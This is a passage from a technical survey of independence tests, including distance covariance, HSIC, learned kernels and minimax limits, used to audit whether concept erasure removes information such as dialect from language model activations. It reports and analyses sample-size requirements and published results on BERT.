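2. For any number u, let each bandwidth's test have level u times its weight. Find the corresponding thresholds by shuffling the labels.
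3. With a second set of shuffles, find the largest u for which at most 5% of the shuffled datasets exceed any of the thresholds.
4. Reject independence if the statistic for the true labels exceeds at least one threshold.

With exact thresholds, u is at least 0.05, so the method is never stricter than a Bonferroni correction with the same weights. When the tests overlap strongly, u can be much larger. Albert and colleagues prove that the combined test's false-negative rate is no higher than that of the best single test run at its Bonferroni level.

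For the five bandwidths in the table, equal weights give each test a level of at least 0.01. The combined test therefore needs at most about 1,150 samples for the mean shift and 110,000 for the running example. Each figure is less than 30% above the lowest in its column, although no single bandwidth is best for both.

The theoretical guarantees are much weaker when the variables have many dimensions. Albert and colleagues study two continuous variables and assume that the difference between their joint density and the product of their separate densities is smooth. For smoothness δ and a total of D coordinates, the smallest difference a test can reliably detect shrinks with the sample size n as n^(−2δ/(4δ + D)). No test can improve on this rate in the worst case, and the combined test achieves it apart from a log log n factor. With δ = 2, halving the detectable difference takes about six times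 as many samples when D = 2 and about 23,000 times as many when D = 50.

Their recommended grid also shrinks as the dimension grows. For 10,000 samples, it contains ten bandwidths when D = 2, one when D = 20, and none when D is 21 or more. An auditor can still combine bandwidths for activations and calibrate the result by shuffling, but these theorems do not show that the grid will include a good bandwidth. The sample sizes in the table are more favourable because they concern particular, simple kinds of dependence rather than the worst case.

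### Testing one coordinate at a time

A marginal test, which sums the distance covariance or HSIC computed separately for each coordinate, can detect nonlinear effects that cancel or disappear in the joint distance.

If the concept raises the variance of half the coordinates by 5% and lowers the variance of the other half by 5%, marginal distance covariance needs about 800 samples instead of 1.4 million, because it adds up 4,096 small differences that do not cancel.

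The marginal test has less power against linear dependence, so it needs a sample of about 1,050 rather than 900 to detect the one-standard-deviation shift. Zhu and colleagues describe the loss of power as moderate, which is fair for distance covariance but less so for HSIC. In one of their linear simulations, with ten samples and 30 coordinates, distance covariance's power fell from 94% to 85%. HSIC's power fell from 94% to 65% with a Gaussian kernel, and from 92% to 47% with a Laplacian kernel.

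A marginal test cannot detect the concept in the running example at any sample size, because each coordinate is independent of the sign of X₁X₂. This failure depends on the choice of axes. Rotating the first two axes by 45 degrees gives U = (X₁ + X₂)/√2 and V = (X₁ − X₂)/√2. Then X₁X₂ = (U² − V²)/2, so C is +1 exactly when |U| is greater than |V|. The variance of U is about 1.64 when C = +1 and 0.36 when C = −1. After this rotation, a marginal test would detect the concept with about 1,200 samples, but the joint test would be no more powerful than before.

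To choose the right rotation, an auditor would already have to know where the concept was. Principal component analysis would not find the rotation in this example, because the activations have the same variance in every direction. A marginal test therefore gives good evidence about effects on single coordinates in the chosen axes but little about combinations of coordinates.

Chakraborty and Zhang (2019), in *A New Framework for Distance and Kernel-based Metrics in High Dimensions*, divide the coordinates into small groups and define a new distance as the square root of the sum of the Euclidean distances within each group. In high dimensions, the resulting statistic behaves like a sum of separate test statistics, one for each group, so it can detect nonlinear dependence that involves several coordinates in one group. Distance covariance computed with the new distance is still zero only under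 independence, and the time to compute the distance grows linearly with the number of coordinates.

Choosing the groups is difficult. Chakraborty and Zhang suggest that it may require knowledge of the subject, and leave a method for finding the best groups to future work. If an auditor divided 4,096 coordinates into random pairs, X₁ and X₂ would be paired with probability 1/4,095. With random groups of 64, the probability that they share a group would be only 1.5%. Some activations have natural groups, such as the outputs of separate attention heads, the units that process the text in parallel within a layer. But a concept may depend on coordinates from several heads.

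### Learning the kernel from data

All the methods so far fix the features before seeing any labels. Xu and colleagues use an extreme example to show why learning the features can help. Let X and Y₀ be independent standard normal variables, and form Y by replacing the fifteenth decimal digit of Y₀ with that of X. X and Y are dependent, but a test based on ordinary distances would need an enormous number of samples to detect this, because the shared digit hardly affects any distance. A test using a feature that extracts only that digit would need about ten.

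The example shows how much the right feature can help, but gives no reason to expect that training would find it. The fifteenth decimal digit changes 10¹⁵ times as a number goes from 0 to 1, and ordinary neural network training is very unlikely to learn a function that changes so often. Language model activations usually could not store that digit, because common 16-bit formats hold only two to four significant digits.

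Xu and colleagues learn a kernel in which a neural network f first converts each input into features:

k(x, x′) = (1 − ε) κ(f(x), f(x′)) + ε q(x, x′)

Here κ and q are Gaussian kernels, κ on the learned features and q on the original input. Training also sets both bandwidths and the weight ε, which starts at 0.01. Keeping ε above zero makes the whole kernel characteristic, even if the network discards information. The second variable has its own network and kernel, but a two-valued concept needs only a delta kernel.

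A natural aim would be to make HSIC as large as possible, but some features increase both HSIC and its random variation. Xu and colleagues instead begin with an approximation to the power of a test with m samples:

power ≈ Φ(√m × HSIC/s − r/(√m × s))

Φ is the standard normal distribution function, s/√m is approximately the standard deviation of the HSIC estimate when the variables are dependent, and r/m is the rejection threshold. As m grows, the first term increases and the second shrinks, so power depends mainly on HSIC/s. Training therefore maximises an estimate of this ratio. In all the reported comparisons, this gave considerably more powerful tests than maximising HSIC alone. The training objective leaves out the threshold term because it is hard to estimate, and including it reduced power on the harder problems.

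The complete procedure is:

1. Split the data into a training part and a test part.
2. On small batches from the training part, estimate HSIC/s and adjust the networks and kernels to increase it.
3. Stop training when the ratio no longer improves on a separate validation set, if there is one.
4. Fix the kernels and run a permutation test with HSIC on the test part.

Training the kernels poorly reduces the test's power but does not make it invalid, because the kernels do not depend on the test data.

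### Why the test part must stay separate

Training the kernel on the test part would cause false alarms because it would fit the features to the true labels but not to the shuffled ones. Testing a probe's scores on its own training data causes false alarms for the same reason. Even selecting the best of 20 independent features this way would give a false alarm in 64% of datasets, and a neural network effectively selects from far more than 20.

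Xu and colleagues note that researchers may use a validation set to choose the network's settings, as long as it does not overlap with the test part. Retraining the network after every shuffle would make the split between training and test data unnecessary, but a test with 500 shuffles would then need 501 training runs.

### How well learned kernels work

In one experiment, Xu and colleagues mixed two normal distributions equally. One coordinate of X and one coordinate of Y had a correlation of +0.5 in the first distribution and −0.5 in the second, so their overall correlation was zero. The other coordinates were noise. HSIC with the median bandwidth reliably detected the dependence in four dimensions with a reasonably large sample, but often missed it in 10 and 15. The learned kernel needed far fewer test samples and had the highest power at every dimension they tried, up to a total of 50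 coordinates. Its power fell slightly as the dimension grew when there were only 100 test samples, but stayed close to 100% with larger test sets.

Those test sets exclude most of the data used. The networks also had 10,000 training samples for problems with up to 30 coordinates and 100,000 for larger ones, plus 2,000 for validation. The results show that a learned kernel can be very efficient once trained, but they don't show that a few hundred labelled samples are enough for the whole procedure.

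In a second experiment, Xu and colleagues compared the methods on the same total amount of data, including any used for training. Methods that needed a split used 70% of each dataset for training, 20% for validation and 10% for testing on some problems, and a split of 60% and 40% on others. Tests with fixed kernels used the whole dataset. The fixed kernels beat some of the methods that needed a split on small datasets but lost to them on large ones.

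For a weak dependence, the ratio of HSIC to its random variation under independence is roughly proportional to the number of test samples. If a fixed test has 80% power on the full dataset, using half the data reduces its power to about 34%. A learned kernel must therefore double this ratio to make up for an even split between training and testing, and increase it tenfold if only 10% of the data remain for testing.

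Tuning a Gaussian bandwidth in the same way requires much less training. It worked fairly well for a wave-like dependence between two scalar variables, but poorly for simulated recordings from a rat's brain, in which the firing rates of eight cells depended subtly on the direction of the rat's head. Learned features did much better on the recordings, which suggests that no bandwidth on the original inputs was suitable.

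In 400 tests on each of nine problems without dependence, the learned HSIC kernel gave false alarms between 4.3% and 6.2% of the time, which is consistent with a true rate of 5%. None of these problems had more than 50 coordinates, so the results do not show how much training data a kernel would need for activations with thousands of coordinates.

### Learning the test itself

In *Deep-testing*, Geenens, Lafaye de Micheaux and Zou (2026) train a network to recognise dependence in general instead of in one dataset. Each training example is a whole simulated sample, labelled by whether its two variables are independent. One version of the network receives an image of the scatter plot, another receives the values of 19 existing dependence measures, and a third combines the two. To calibrate the test, they simulate many more samples in which the variables are independent and set the threshold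 so that at most 5% of the network's scores on these samples exceed it.

In a large simulation study, deep-testing had higher overall power than all 19 competing methods across a wide range of complex dependences. It trains on simulated data, so the auditor does not have to set aside part of the real sample for training.

Geenens and colleagues studied only pairs of one-dimensional continuous variables, and describe their work as a proof of concept. Their test could compare a single coordinate of an activation, or the score of a probe trained on other data, with a continuous concept such as the strength of a sentiment. It does not apply directly to a full activation or to a binary concept. Extending it would require simulated training data that resemble the ways real activations might encode a concept.

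### Matching the test to the dependence

An auditor who suspects several forms of dependence can combine different tests in the same way as different bandwidths. The auditor should choose the tests before seeing any results, because choosing afterward makes it easy to pick one that fails to reject independence.

| Suspected dependence | Suitable test | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Different group means | Distance covariance on standardised activations | Little power against most nonlinear dependence in high dimensions |
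| Different spread or shape in single coordinates | Marginal distance covariance or HSIC | Misses combinations of coordinates and depends on the axes |
| Different relationships between pairs of coordinates | HSIC with a squared inner product or a small bandwidth | May need tens of thousands of samples |
| Nonlinear dependence within known groups of coordinates | Group distances of Chakraborty and Zhang | Misses combinations that appear only across groups |
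| Dependence at an unknown scale | HSIC with several bandwidths and corrected levels | Needs somewhat more data than the best single bandwidth |
| Unknown nonlinear dependence, with many labelled samples | HSIC with a learned kernel | Needs separate training data, and training may miss the dependence |
| Complex dependence between two single continuous variables | Deep-testing | Does not cover full activations |

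## What no finite sample can rule out

Each sample size in the last two sections applies to one particular dependence. An auditor who wants to report that activations are independent of a concept would prefer a sample size large enough to detect every dependence above a given strength. No such sample size exists for distance covariance, HSIC or any other test unless the auditor assumes something about the form of the dependence.

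### Detection in the end and detection by a deadline

Distance covariance and HSIC with characteristic kernels give *consistent* tests, meaning that their power against any fixed dependence approaches 100% as the sample grows. This is because the population value is positive and the rejection threshold eventually falls below it. But the sample size needed depends on the dependence. A test has *uniform* power if one sample size gives high power against all dependences of at least a given strength. Kim and colleagues point out that most earlier work on permutation tests studied power against fixed sequences of alternatives, which does not establish uniform power.

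*BET on Independence* (Zhang, 2016) gives an example of strong dependence that many tests miss. A square is divided into a grid of equal cells, both diagonals are drawn in each cell, and a point is picked at random from these lines. Its coordinates x and y are each uniform between 0 and 1. By one common measure, the total variation distance, they are as far from independent as possible, because the point always lies on lines, which have no area. With an 8 × 8 grid, knowing x leaves only 16 possible values for y. Yet many tests based on kernels or on cumulative distributions had no power against this pattern with 20,000 samples, even though the lines are easy to see in a scatter plot.

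A finer grid makes the problem harder because the points cover the square more evenly and the joint cumulative distribution approaches that of two independent variables. Zhang proves that for every sample size and essentially every test at level α, there is a distribution far from independence in total variation against which the test has power barely above α.

### The theorem and its terms

Berrett, Kontoyiannis and Samworth (2020), in *Optimal Rates for Independence Testing via U-Statistic Permutation Tests*, prove a more quantitative version. They measure the strength of a dependence by the squared distance between the joint density f and the product of the separate densities:

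D(f) = ∫∫ (f(x, c) − f_X(x) f_C(c))² dx dc

In the simplest case, X and C are both uniform between 0 and 1, so the joint density under independence is 1 everywhere.

The theorem also uses *basis functions*, such as sines and cosines of every frequency. These functions are uncorrelated with one another, have a mean square of 1, and together can represent any density with a finite mean square. Multiplying a basis function of x by one of c gives a possible direction of dependence. Let M be the set of directions that the auditor has not ruled out, and |M| their number. Then for any test at level α with n samples, and any strength ρ² small enough to keep the densities from becoming negative, there is a dependence f* with D(f*) = ρ² such that

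power against f* ≤ α + ε + √( ((1 + ρ²)ⁿ − 1) α / |M| )

The terms have the following roles:

- α is the false-alarm rate, which a test reaches even if it ignores the data and rejects at random.
- ε is any positive number, however small.
- (1 + ρ²)ⁿ − 1 grows with the strength of the dependence and with the sample size, so both can raise the limit on power.
- |M| lowers the limit, because the dependence could lie in more directions.

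If the auditor rules out nothing and X is continuous, |M| is infinite, so the last term is zero for every n and the power against f* is at most α + ε.

The proof considers one candidate dependence for each direction:

1. For each direction p in M, let the joint density be 1 + ρp. Every candidate has the same strength, ρ².
2. Expand the probability that the test rejects under this density. The first term is the false-alarm rate, and the others measure how strongly the test's decision correlates with products of p over one or more of the samples.
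3. These products are uncorrelated with one another, both within a direction and between directions. The squares of all the correlations therefore add up to at most the mean square of the decision, which is at most α because the decision lies between 0 and 1.
4. With |M| directions sharing a total of α, at least one has a share of at most α/|M|, apart from an arbitrarily small amount when |M| is infinite. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality converts that share into the limit on power.

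A test thus has a fixed total sensitivity, and its design determines how that sensitivity is divided among different kinds of dependence. Distance covariance is most sensitive to low-frequency dependence, so it would almost entirely miss the high-frequency dependence in the earlier example, where two variables share only their fifteenth decimal digit.

The second half of the theorem shows that, for the same f*, there is a permutation test with high power once n exceeds a constant divided by ρ². The sample therefore contains enough information to detect the dependence if the auditor knows what form of dependence to test for. It follows that no single test is the most powerful against every alternative. The theorem is also weaker than the result for conditional independence tests, which without assumptions have no useful power against any alternative.

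Berrett and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the density 1 + sin(2πωx) sin(2πωy), whose strength of dependence, D = 1/4, and mutual information are the same at every frequency ω. Their test adds up estimated squared dependences over all frequencies up to a chosen limit. In simulations, it performed very well below the limit, but above it the power dropped to the false-alarm rate. Raising the limit lets the test detect higher frequencies but reduces its power at low ones, because each additional coefficient it estimates adds noise.

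### A concept with two values

The problem remains when the concept is binary. A binary C has only one basis function besides the constant, but the number of directions, |M|, is the product of the counts for X and for C, so it is still infinite if X has infinitely many basis functions. Berrett and colleagues note that their theory covers this case.

Pichler, Piantanida and Koliander (2020), in *On the Estimation of Information Measures of Continuous Distributions*, illustrate the reason with a construction. Suppose the range of one coordinate is divided into ten billion cells of equal probability, and a coin toss for each cell labels it 0 or 1. Let the concept C be the label of the cell that contains X, so that the activation determines C exactly.

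If an auditor draws 10,000 samples, the probability that any two fall in the same cell is at most 0.5%. If none do, the labels in the sample are independent coin tosses, as they would be if C were independent of X. A test at level 0.05 therefore has at most 5.5% power when averaged over all the ways of labelling the cells, so there is at least one labelling for which its power is no higher than that. Rounding does not help much in practice, because even three coordinates in a 16-bit format, with up to 65,536 values each, have about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ combinations.

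Berrett and colleagues prove a guarantee for discrete data that needs no smoothness assumption and holds for any number of cells. It applies when √D exceeds a constant divided by √n, where D is here a sum over cells. But if J equally likely cells determine a balanced binary concept, D is 1/(2J), so the guarantee requires a sample size proportional to J.

Nobody expects a language model to label ten billion cells at random. A milder example shows that the theorem also matters for dependences that a network could plausibly produce. Let the activations have 4,096 independent standard normal coordinates, and suppose that for one unknown pair of them, C agrees with the sign of their product 55% of the time. There are about 8.4 million pairs, and in the theorem's terms ρ = 0.1. With 1,000 samples, the limit on power is

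0.05 + √(20,958 × 0.05 / 8,386,560) ≈ 0.061

So every test at level 0.05, including one that uses a kernel or neural network trained on the same samples, has at most about 6.1% power against at least one of the pairs. An auditor who knew which pair to test for could detect the dependence about 89% of the time with the same data.

The theorem also separates the weaknesses of distance covariance from the limits on all tests. In the running example, where the sign of X₁X₂ gives C exactly, distance covariance needs about 4.5 million samples. A test that checked all 8.4 million pairs of coordinates for a perfect match would need about 30, because the chance that unrelated labels match some pair on all 30 samples is below 1%. This search works because its designer guessed the right family of dependences. If C could instead be the sign of the product of any subset of the coordinates, there would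 be 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ − 1 candidates, and with 4,000 samples every test would have almost exactly 5% power against at least one of them.

### What smoothness assumptions buy

To obtain a guarantee, an auditor must limit the directions in which a dependence can lie, usually by assuming that the difference between the joint density and the product of the marginal densities is smooth. The Sobolev version of this assumption gives each direction a weight that grows as its frequency to the power s. It then requires the difference's squared coefficients, each multiplied by the squared weight for its direction, to sum to at most r². A larger s or a smaller r requires a smoother dependence.

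For the sine density above, the assumption caps the frequency ω at (2r)^(1/s), which is 10 when s = 2 and r = 50. More generally, a dependence of strength ρ² cannot lie in a single direction whose weight exceeds r/ρ, so |M| becomes finite and a large enough sample can cover it.

The best test then balances two errors. If it includes too few directions, it misses part of the dependence. If it includes m directions, the smallest detectable ρ grows as m^(1/4)/√n because of the added noise. Choosing m to make the errors equal gives the *minimax separation rate*, the smallest distance ρ that a test can reliably detect in the worst case:

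ρ ≈ n^(−2s/(4s + d))

Here d is the number of coordinates of X and C together, or of X alone when the concept is binary. Berrett and colleagues prove that their test achieves this rate and that, under weak conditions, no test can beat it by more than a constant factor. This is the rate given above for the combined HSIC test of Albert and colleagues.

Solving for the sample size gives n ≈ ρ^(−(2 + d/(2s))). The table lists n for ρ = 0.1, ignoring constants, which depend on s and d.

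| Dimensions d | Samples if s = 2 | Samples if s = 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 316 | 133 |
| 8 | 10,000 | 316 |
| 20 | 10 million | 1,800 |
| 50 | 3 × 10¹⁴ | 130,000 |
| 4,096 | 10¹⁰²⁶ | 10²⁵⁸ |

Smoothness greatly reduces the sample needed at moderate dimensions. In 20 dimensions, raising s from 2 to 8 cuts it from ten million to under two thousand. With all 4,096 coordinates, an audit is infeasible under either assumption. These are worst-case figures, and detecting simple dependences, such as a shift in one coordinate, takes far fewer samples.

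The auditor does not need to know s exactly, because the combined HSIC test adapts to it, though the test's log log n factor is equivalent to losing about half the data at 10,000 samples. It is harder to justify assuming any smoothness at all. Pichler and colleagues stress that samples cannot confirm such assumptions, because the roughest possible dependence produces data that look like independence, as the labelled cells show. The auditor has to justify them from knowledge of the system that produced the data. For a language model, the auditor could argue that the layers that take an activation as input compute fairly smooth functions of it, so they could make little use of a dependence that alternates over tiny distances. This argument is reasonable for a model's own use of a concept, but weaker against someone who deliberately encodes information for a separate decoder.

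Zhang instead weakens the hypothesis. His test divides each variable into 2, 4, 8 and more intervals and looks for dependence between the intervals. It has uniform power at each fixed resolution, and a non-rejection concerns only dependence at that resolution. He develops the method for two scalar continuous variables. Dividing each of 4,096 activation coordinates into just two intervals would give 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ cells.

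### Low-dimensional structure

Activations may lie on a curved surface with only a few dimensions, called a manifold. The number of dimensions that matters could then be much smaller than p. This *intrinsic dimension* differs from the effective dimension used earlier. A single curve that winds through all 4,096 coordinates has an intrinsic dimension of 1, even if its variance is spread equally over every direction.

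Cheng and Xie (2021), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data*, prove that if two groups lie on a smooth d-dimensional manifold and their densities on it are smooth, the sample size that guarantees a kernel test high power to distinguish them depends on d and not on the number of coordinates. For s = 2 and the same separation, the sample size they show to be sufficient is the square of the figure in the table, ignoring constants, or about 100,000 in two dimensions. Their result requires a bandwidth that shrinks as the sample grows. In their experiments on images of handwritten digits, a bandwidth far below the median distance worked better than the median.

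The intrinsic dimension need not be known in advance. *Global and Local Two-Sample Tests via Regression* (2018) proposes running a nearest-neighbour test tuned to each possible dimension, with a Bonferroni correction, and proves that the combined test achieves the same rate as one tuned to the true dimension.

Cheng and Xie mention features from deep networks as a natural case for the manifold assumption, but an auditor cannot assume that it holds. Their theorem allows for noise around the manifold only if the noise's standard deviation in each coordinate is below roughly the bandwidth divided by √p, where p is the number of coordinates. For 4,096 coordinates, that is 1/64 of the bandwidth. Under that condition, the guarantee depends only on how the two groups differ along the manifold. It does not cover a concept that affects only the small deviations from the manifold, which is a particular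 concern after erasure.

Low dimension does not limit roughness either. The ten billion labelled cells lie along a single coordinate, so an auditor who shows that the activations form a one-dimensional curve still has to assume that the concept varies smoothly along it.

### Dependence on rare inputs

A dependence can also escape detection simply because the sample does not contain it. Suppose a concept shows in the activations on only one input in 10,000, for instance when the text includes an unusual phrase, and is independent of them otherwise. The concept itself may be common. A random sample of 5,000 inputs contains no such input with probability

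(1 − 1/10,000)⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

In those 61% of samples, the data have exactly the distribution they would have under independence. Even a test that rejected whenever a revealing input appeared would therefore have at most about 42% power: 39% from the samples that contain such an input, plus 5% of the remaining 61%. The auditor would need about 30,000 inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one revealing input.

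McAllester and Stratos (2018) state in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information* that if an event has probability at most 1/n, a sample of n misses it entirely with probability at least 1/4. For large n and an event of probability exactly 1/n, the chance of missing it is about 37%. So a random sample of n inputs cannot give strong evidence about behaviour that occurs once in n inputs or less often.

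Distance covariance and HSIC average over all pairs of inputs, so a few revealing inputs in the sample are rarely enough for them to detect a dependence. Suppose the concept shifts one of 4,096 standard normal coordinates by ten standard deviations, but only on one in 10,000 of the inputs where it is present. The groups' means then differ by 0.001 standard deviations. By the approximation used in earlier sections, distance covariance needs about 900 million samples to detect this with 80% power. A test that counted extreme values of the shifted coordinate would need about 130,000 samples, enough to collect five or more extremes, all from the same group.

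Unlike the dependence in the labelled cells, rare dependence is weak on average. If the concept is balanced and the revealing inputs are recognisable from the activations, the mutual information is at most 0.0001 bits, however clearly those inputs reveal the concept. An auditor concerned with average leakage may reasonably ignore this. But the average can be the wrong measure for monitoring, because a model that handles a million requests a day would receive the revealing phrase about 100 times.

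### Why mutual information does not avoid the problem

A mutual information estimate close to zero does not establish that the activations contain almost nothing about the concept. The results above could be blamed on poor measures of dependence, since the population value of mutual information, unlike that of HSIC, does not depend on the geometry of the activations or decline as the sine density's frequency rises. But the auditor has only an estimate from a sample, and these properties belong to the population value.

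McAllester and Stratos proved that a sample can support only a limited lower bound on mutual information. Their result covers any method that, for every possible distribution, returns a number below the true mutual information with 99% probability. With n ≥ 50 samples, this number is at most 2 ln n + 5 nats with probability at least 96% (a nat is about 1.44 bits). The limit exists because hardly any outcome appears twice in n samples from a set of about n² outcomes, so they look the same as samples from a much larger set.

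This theorem does not constrain lower bounds for a binary concept, although researchers sometimes cite it as a general warning about mutual information. At 10,000 samples its ceiling is about 23 nats, while a binary concept can share at most ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The theorem also concerns only lower bounds, which can show an auditor that information is present but not that it is absent. For a binary concept, lower bounds are easy to obtain. The entropy of C minus a probe's cross-entropy on new data is, apart from sampling error, a lower bound on the mutual information. If the probe never assigns a label a probability below 1%, the standard interval that McAllester and Stratos give puts this error at no more than about 0.06 nats with 10,000 samples and 95% confidence.

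To show absence, the auditor needs an upper bound on the mutual information, and the construction by Pichler and colleagues applies to such bounds. Suppose a method gives an upper bound that is correct with 95% probability for every distribution. For the labelled cells the true value is ln 2, so the bound must be at least ln 2 in 95% of samples. When X and C are independent, the samples look the same except for the 0.5% chance of a shared cell, so the bound must also be at least ln 2 in about 94.5% of those samples. Since ln 2 is the largest possible value for a binary concept, the bound excludes nothing. Pichler and colleagues also prove that, for any consistent estimator and any large enough sample size, some labelling makes the estimate almost always close to zero although X determines C.

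They also show that for a continuous concept, a rare dependence can carry an unlimited amount of mutual information. In their construction, one variable reproduces the other with extreme precision on a small fraction of inputs. This matters less for activations, because contributing even one nat through one input in 10,000 would require a match accurate to about e^(−10,000), far beyond the precision of any number format that language models use.

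McAllester and Stratos suggest estimating mutual information as a difference between two entropies, each approximated by the cross-entropy of a fitted model. The result is not guaranteed to be an upper or lower bound, but it can be accurate. On simulated normal data with a true value of 106 nats, their estimate was 104, while a popular lower-bound method returned 4.85. They estimated about 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for randomly shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero. That error is small relative to 120 bits, but it is more than twice the one bit that a binary concept can contain at most.

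## What the tests found on language model representations

Simai and colleagues ran the same HSIC test on a language model's activations at three sample sizes, before and after erasing a concept. Their results show on real data that an independence test can miss a dependence that it detects in a larger sample. They also trained probes on the erased activations, so the HSIC results can be compared with those from probing.

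### An eraser tested with HSIC

The eraser has two neural networks. An encoder turns each activation into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder reconstructs the activation from the code and the concept label. Because the decoder receives the label separately, the code can omit the label without making the reconstruction worse. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a multiple of the HSIC between the code and the label. The code is the erased activation.

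Simai and colleagues tested the eraser on BERT's activations for two collections of tweets. The task in DIAL-MENTION is to predict whether a tweet mentions another user, and the task in DIAL-SENTIMENT is to predict whether it is happy or sad. The concept is race, although the labels record dialect, either African-American English or Standard American English. African-American English makes up half of DIAL-MENTION and 37% of DIAL-SENTIMENT.

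Simai and colleagues ran the test on held-out tweets, with a Gaussian kernel on the codes and a delta kernel on the labels. They compared the HSIC with its values after 500 shuffles, at a significance level of 0.05, and repeated this on 20 disjoint subsamples of each size. The table gives the number of subsamples in which the test rejected independence.

| Data | Activations | 1,000 tweets | 2,000 tweets | 5,000 tweets |
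|---|---|---|---|---|
| DIAL-MENTION | Original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-MENTION | Erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 13 of 20 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | Original BERT | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| DIAL-SENTIMENT | Erased | 0 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 |

If the codes were independent of the labels and the subsamples were independent of one another, the probability of ten or more rejections would be about one in 100 million. The erased activations therefore still depend on dialect in both datasets, even though the test never detected this with 1,000 tweets.

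The rejection counts show roughly how power grows with sample size. For DIAL-MENTION, the test rejected independence 13 times out of 20 with 5,000 tweets, an estimated power of 65%. By the normal approximation from the earlier sections, a test with that power would have about 20% power at 2,000 tweets and 11% at 1,000. This predicts about four and two rejections out of 20, close to the observed four and zero. Reaching 80% power would take about 6,100 tweets, but this estimate is uncertain because 13 rejections out of 20 are compatible with a true rate from 41% to 85%, which puts the required sample between about 4,700 and 8,800. The same calculation gives about 7,600 tweets for DIAL-SENTIMENT.

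Twenty non-rejections in a row are only weak evidence of independence here. If each test has 11% power, such a run has a probability of about 10%, compared with 36% under independence. The run is therefore only 3.5 times as probable under independence, short of the ratio of 8 that counts as moderately strong evidence. A single test on all 20,000 tweets would almost certainly have rejected independence. Splitting the data helps estimate power but makes a weak dependence harder to detect.

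The original BERT activations serve as a positive control, showing that the test detects strong dependence but not that it can detect what remains after erasure. Simai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty in HSIC with a bootstrap, which recomputes it on many random resamples of the data. They then compared the lower end of the 90% interval for the original activations with the upper end for the erased ones. By this cautious comparison, HSIC fell by a factor of at least 84 on DIAL-MENTION and 67 on DIAL-SENTIMENT. If chance variation in HSIC is similar before and after erasure, a test that needs erased activations from 6,100 tweets to detect dependence would need original activations from at most about 73.

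Erasure reduced HSIC by a factor of 84, but HSIC is a squared quantity, so the distance between the two groups' mean kernel features fell only by a factor of about 9. Probe accuracy relative to chance fell by a smaller factor still. Akbari and colleagues' probes predicted dialect from the original BERT activations for DIAL-MENTION with about 80% accuracy, 30 points above chance. The best probe that Simai and colleagues report for the erased activations was still about 7 points above chance.

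### What probes found after the same erasure

Simai and colleagues checked the results from their main neural network probe by also training a smaller neural network, a support vector machine (SVM) with a Gaussian kernel, and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The SVM separates the groups with a boundary in the kernel's feature space, while the nearest-neighbour classifier predicts a label from the most similar training examples. The table shows how accurately each probe predicted the concept after erasure, including gender in the biography dataset.

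| Probe | Biographies | DIAL-MENTION | DIAL-SENTIMENT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the majority | 53.7% | 50.1% | 63.1% |
| Neural network | 55.6% | 52.9% | 64.1% |
| Support vector machine | 54.3% | 56.0% | 63.8% |
| Nearest neighbours | 56.8% | 57.3% | 62.4% |

On DIAL-MENTION, the nearest-neighbour probe beat the majority rate by 7.2 percentage points. With 1,000 test tweets, the standard error of the accuracy under independence would be

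√(0.501 × 0.499/1,000) ≈ 0.016

or 1.6 points. The gap is therefore about 4.6 standard errors, so 1,000 test tweets would be enough to reject independence decisively. About 300 would give 80% power. Simai and colleagues tried several settings or restarts for each probe, 12 in total, but even a Bonferroni correction for 12 attempts leaves a p-value below 0.0001 with 1,000 test tweets. HSIC did not reject independence in any of its 20 subsamples of the same size.

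This comparison assumes that the probes and the HSIC test examined the same codes. Both analyses concern the same eraser and datasets, but Simai and colleagues do not say whether both used the same trained encoder. They trained each configuration with five random seeds, and their main results for the tweets include two strengths of the HSIC penalty. If the encoders differed, the remaining dependence could differ too, so the comparison is only approximate.

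The accuracy also puts a lower bound on the remaining dependence. With two equally common groups, 57.3% accuracy requires their distributions to differ by at least 0.146 in total variation distance, which ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that never overlap. It also requires at least 0.015 bits of mutual information, out of the one bit in a balanced label. This is a small average amount per tweet, but it could matter to someone who can combine many tweets by the same author.

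### Comparing probes with HSIC as tests of independence

The calculation above counts only the test tweets, but the probe was also trained on labelled data. HSIC with a fixed kernel has no training step, so it can detect dependence only from the sample being tested. Simai and colleagues do not say how many examples they used to train the probes, but they trained the eraser in batches of 16,384, so the probe probably had many times more labelled data than an HSIC test on 1,000 tweets.

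A fair comparison would give both methods the same total number of labelled samples. With 5,000 held-out tweets from DIAL-MENTION, HSIC can use all of them and has about 65% power. A probe could train on 4,000 and test on the other 1,000, in which case it would need a true accuracy of about 53.3% to match HSIC's power. An even split would lower that to about 52.1% but leave less training data. The nearest-neighbour probe reached 57.3% with its original training data, so with the 4,000/1,000 split it could lose more than half of its advantage over guessing and still match HSIC. Simai and colleagues did not run this comparison, so the probe's accuracy with 4,000 training tweets is unknown.

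Probes have another advantage in auditing an eraser. Unlike an HSIC test, a probe can learn from the eraser's training data, as long as the auditor tests it on new samples, so all the held-out data can be used for testing. However, if the eraser removed more dependence from its training data than from new data, a probe trained on the same data may miss the dependence that remains in new data. Training a second probe on part of the held-out data guards against this.

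On DIAL-SENTIMENT, HSIC detected dependence better than the probes did. The most accurate probe was only 1.0 point more accurate than always guessing the majority class, and an auditor would need about 14,000 test tweets to detect a gap that small with 80% power. HSIC rejected independence in half of the 5,000-tweet subsamples and didn't need training data.

The likely reason is that accuracy is a poor measure when one group is larger. Since 37% of the tweets are in African-American English, the most accurate guess for any tweet is Standard American English unless the activation raises the probability of African-American English above 50%. Suppose the activation changes that probability to 25% for half the tweets and 49% for the others. The best classifier would still guess Standard American English every time, with 63% accuracy. But the activations would contain about 0.045 bits of information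 about the label, roughly three times the minimum implied by 57.3% accuracy on balanced data. Balancing the groups, or measuring the probe by its cross-entropy or ranking performance, would reveal this dependence.

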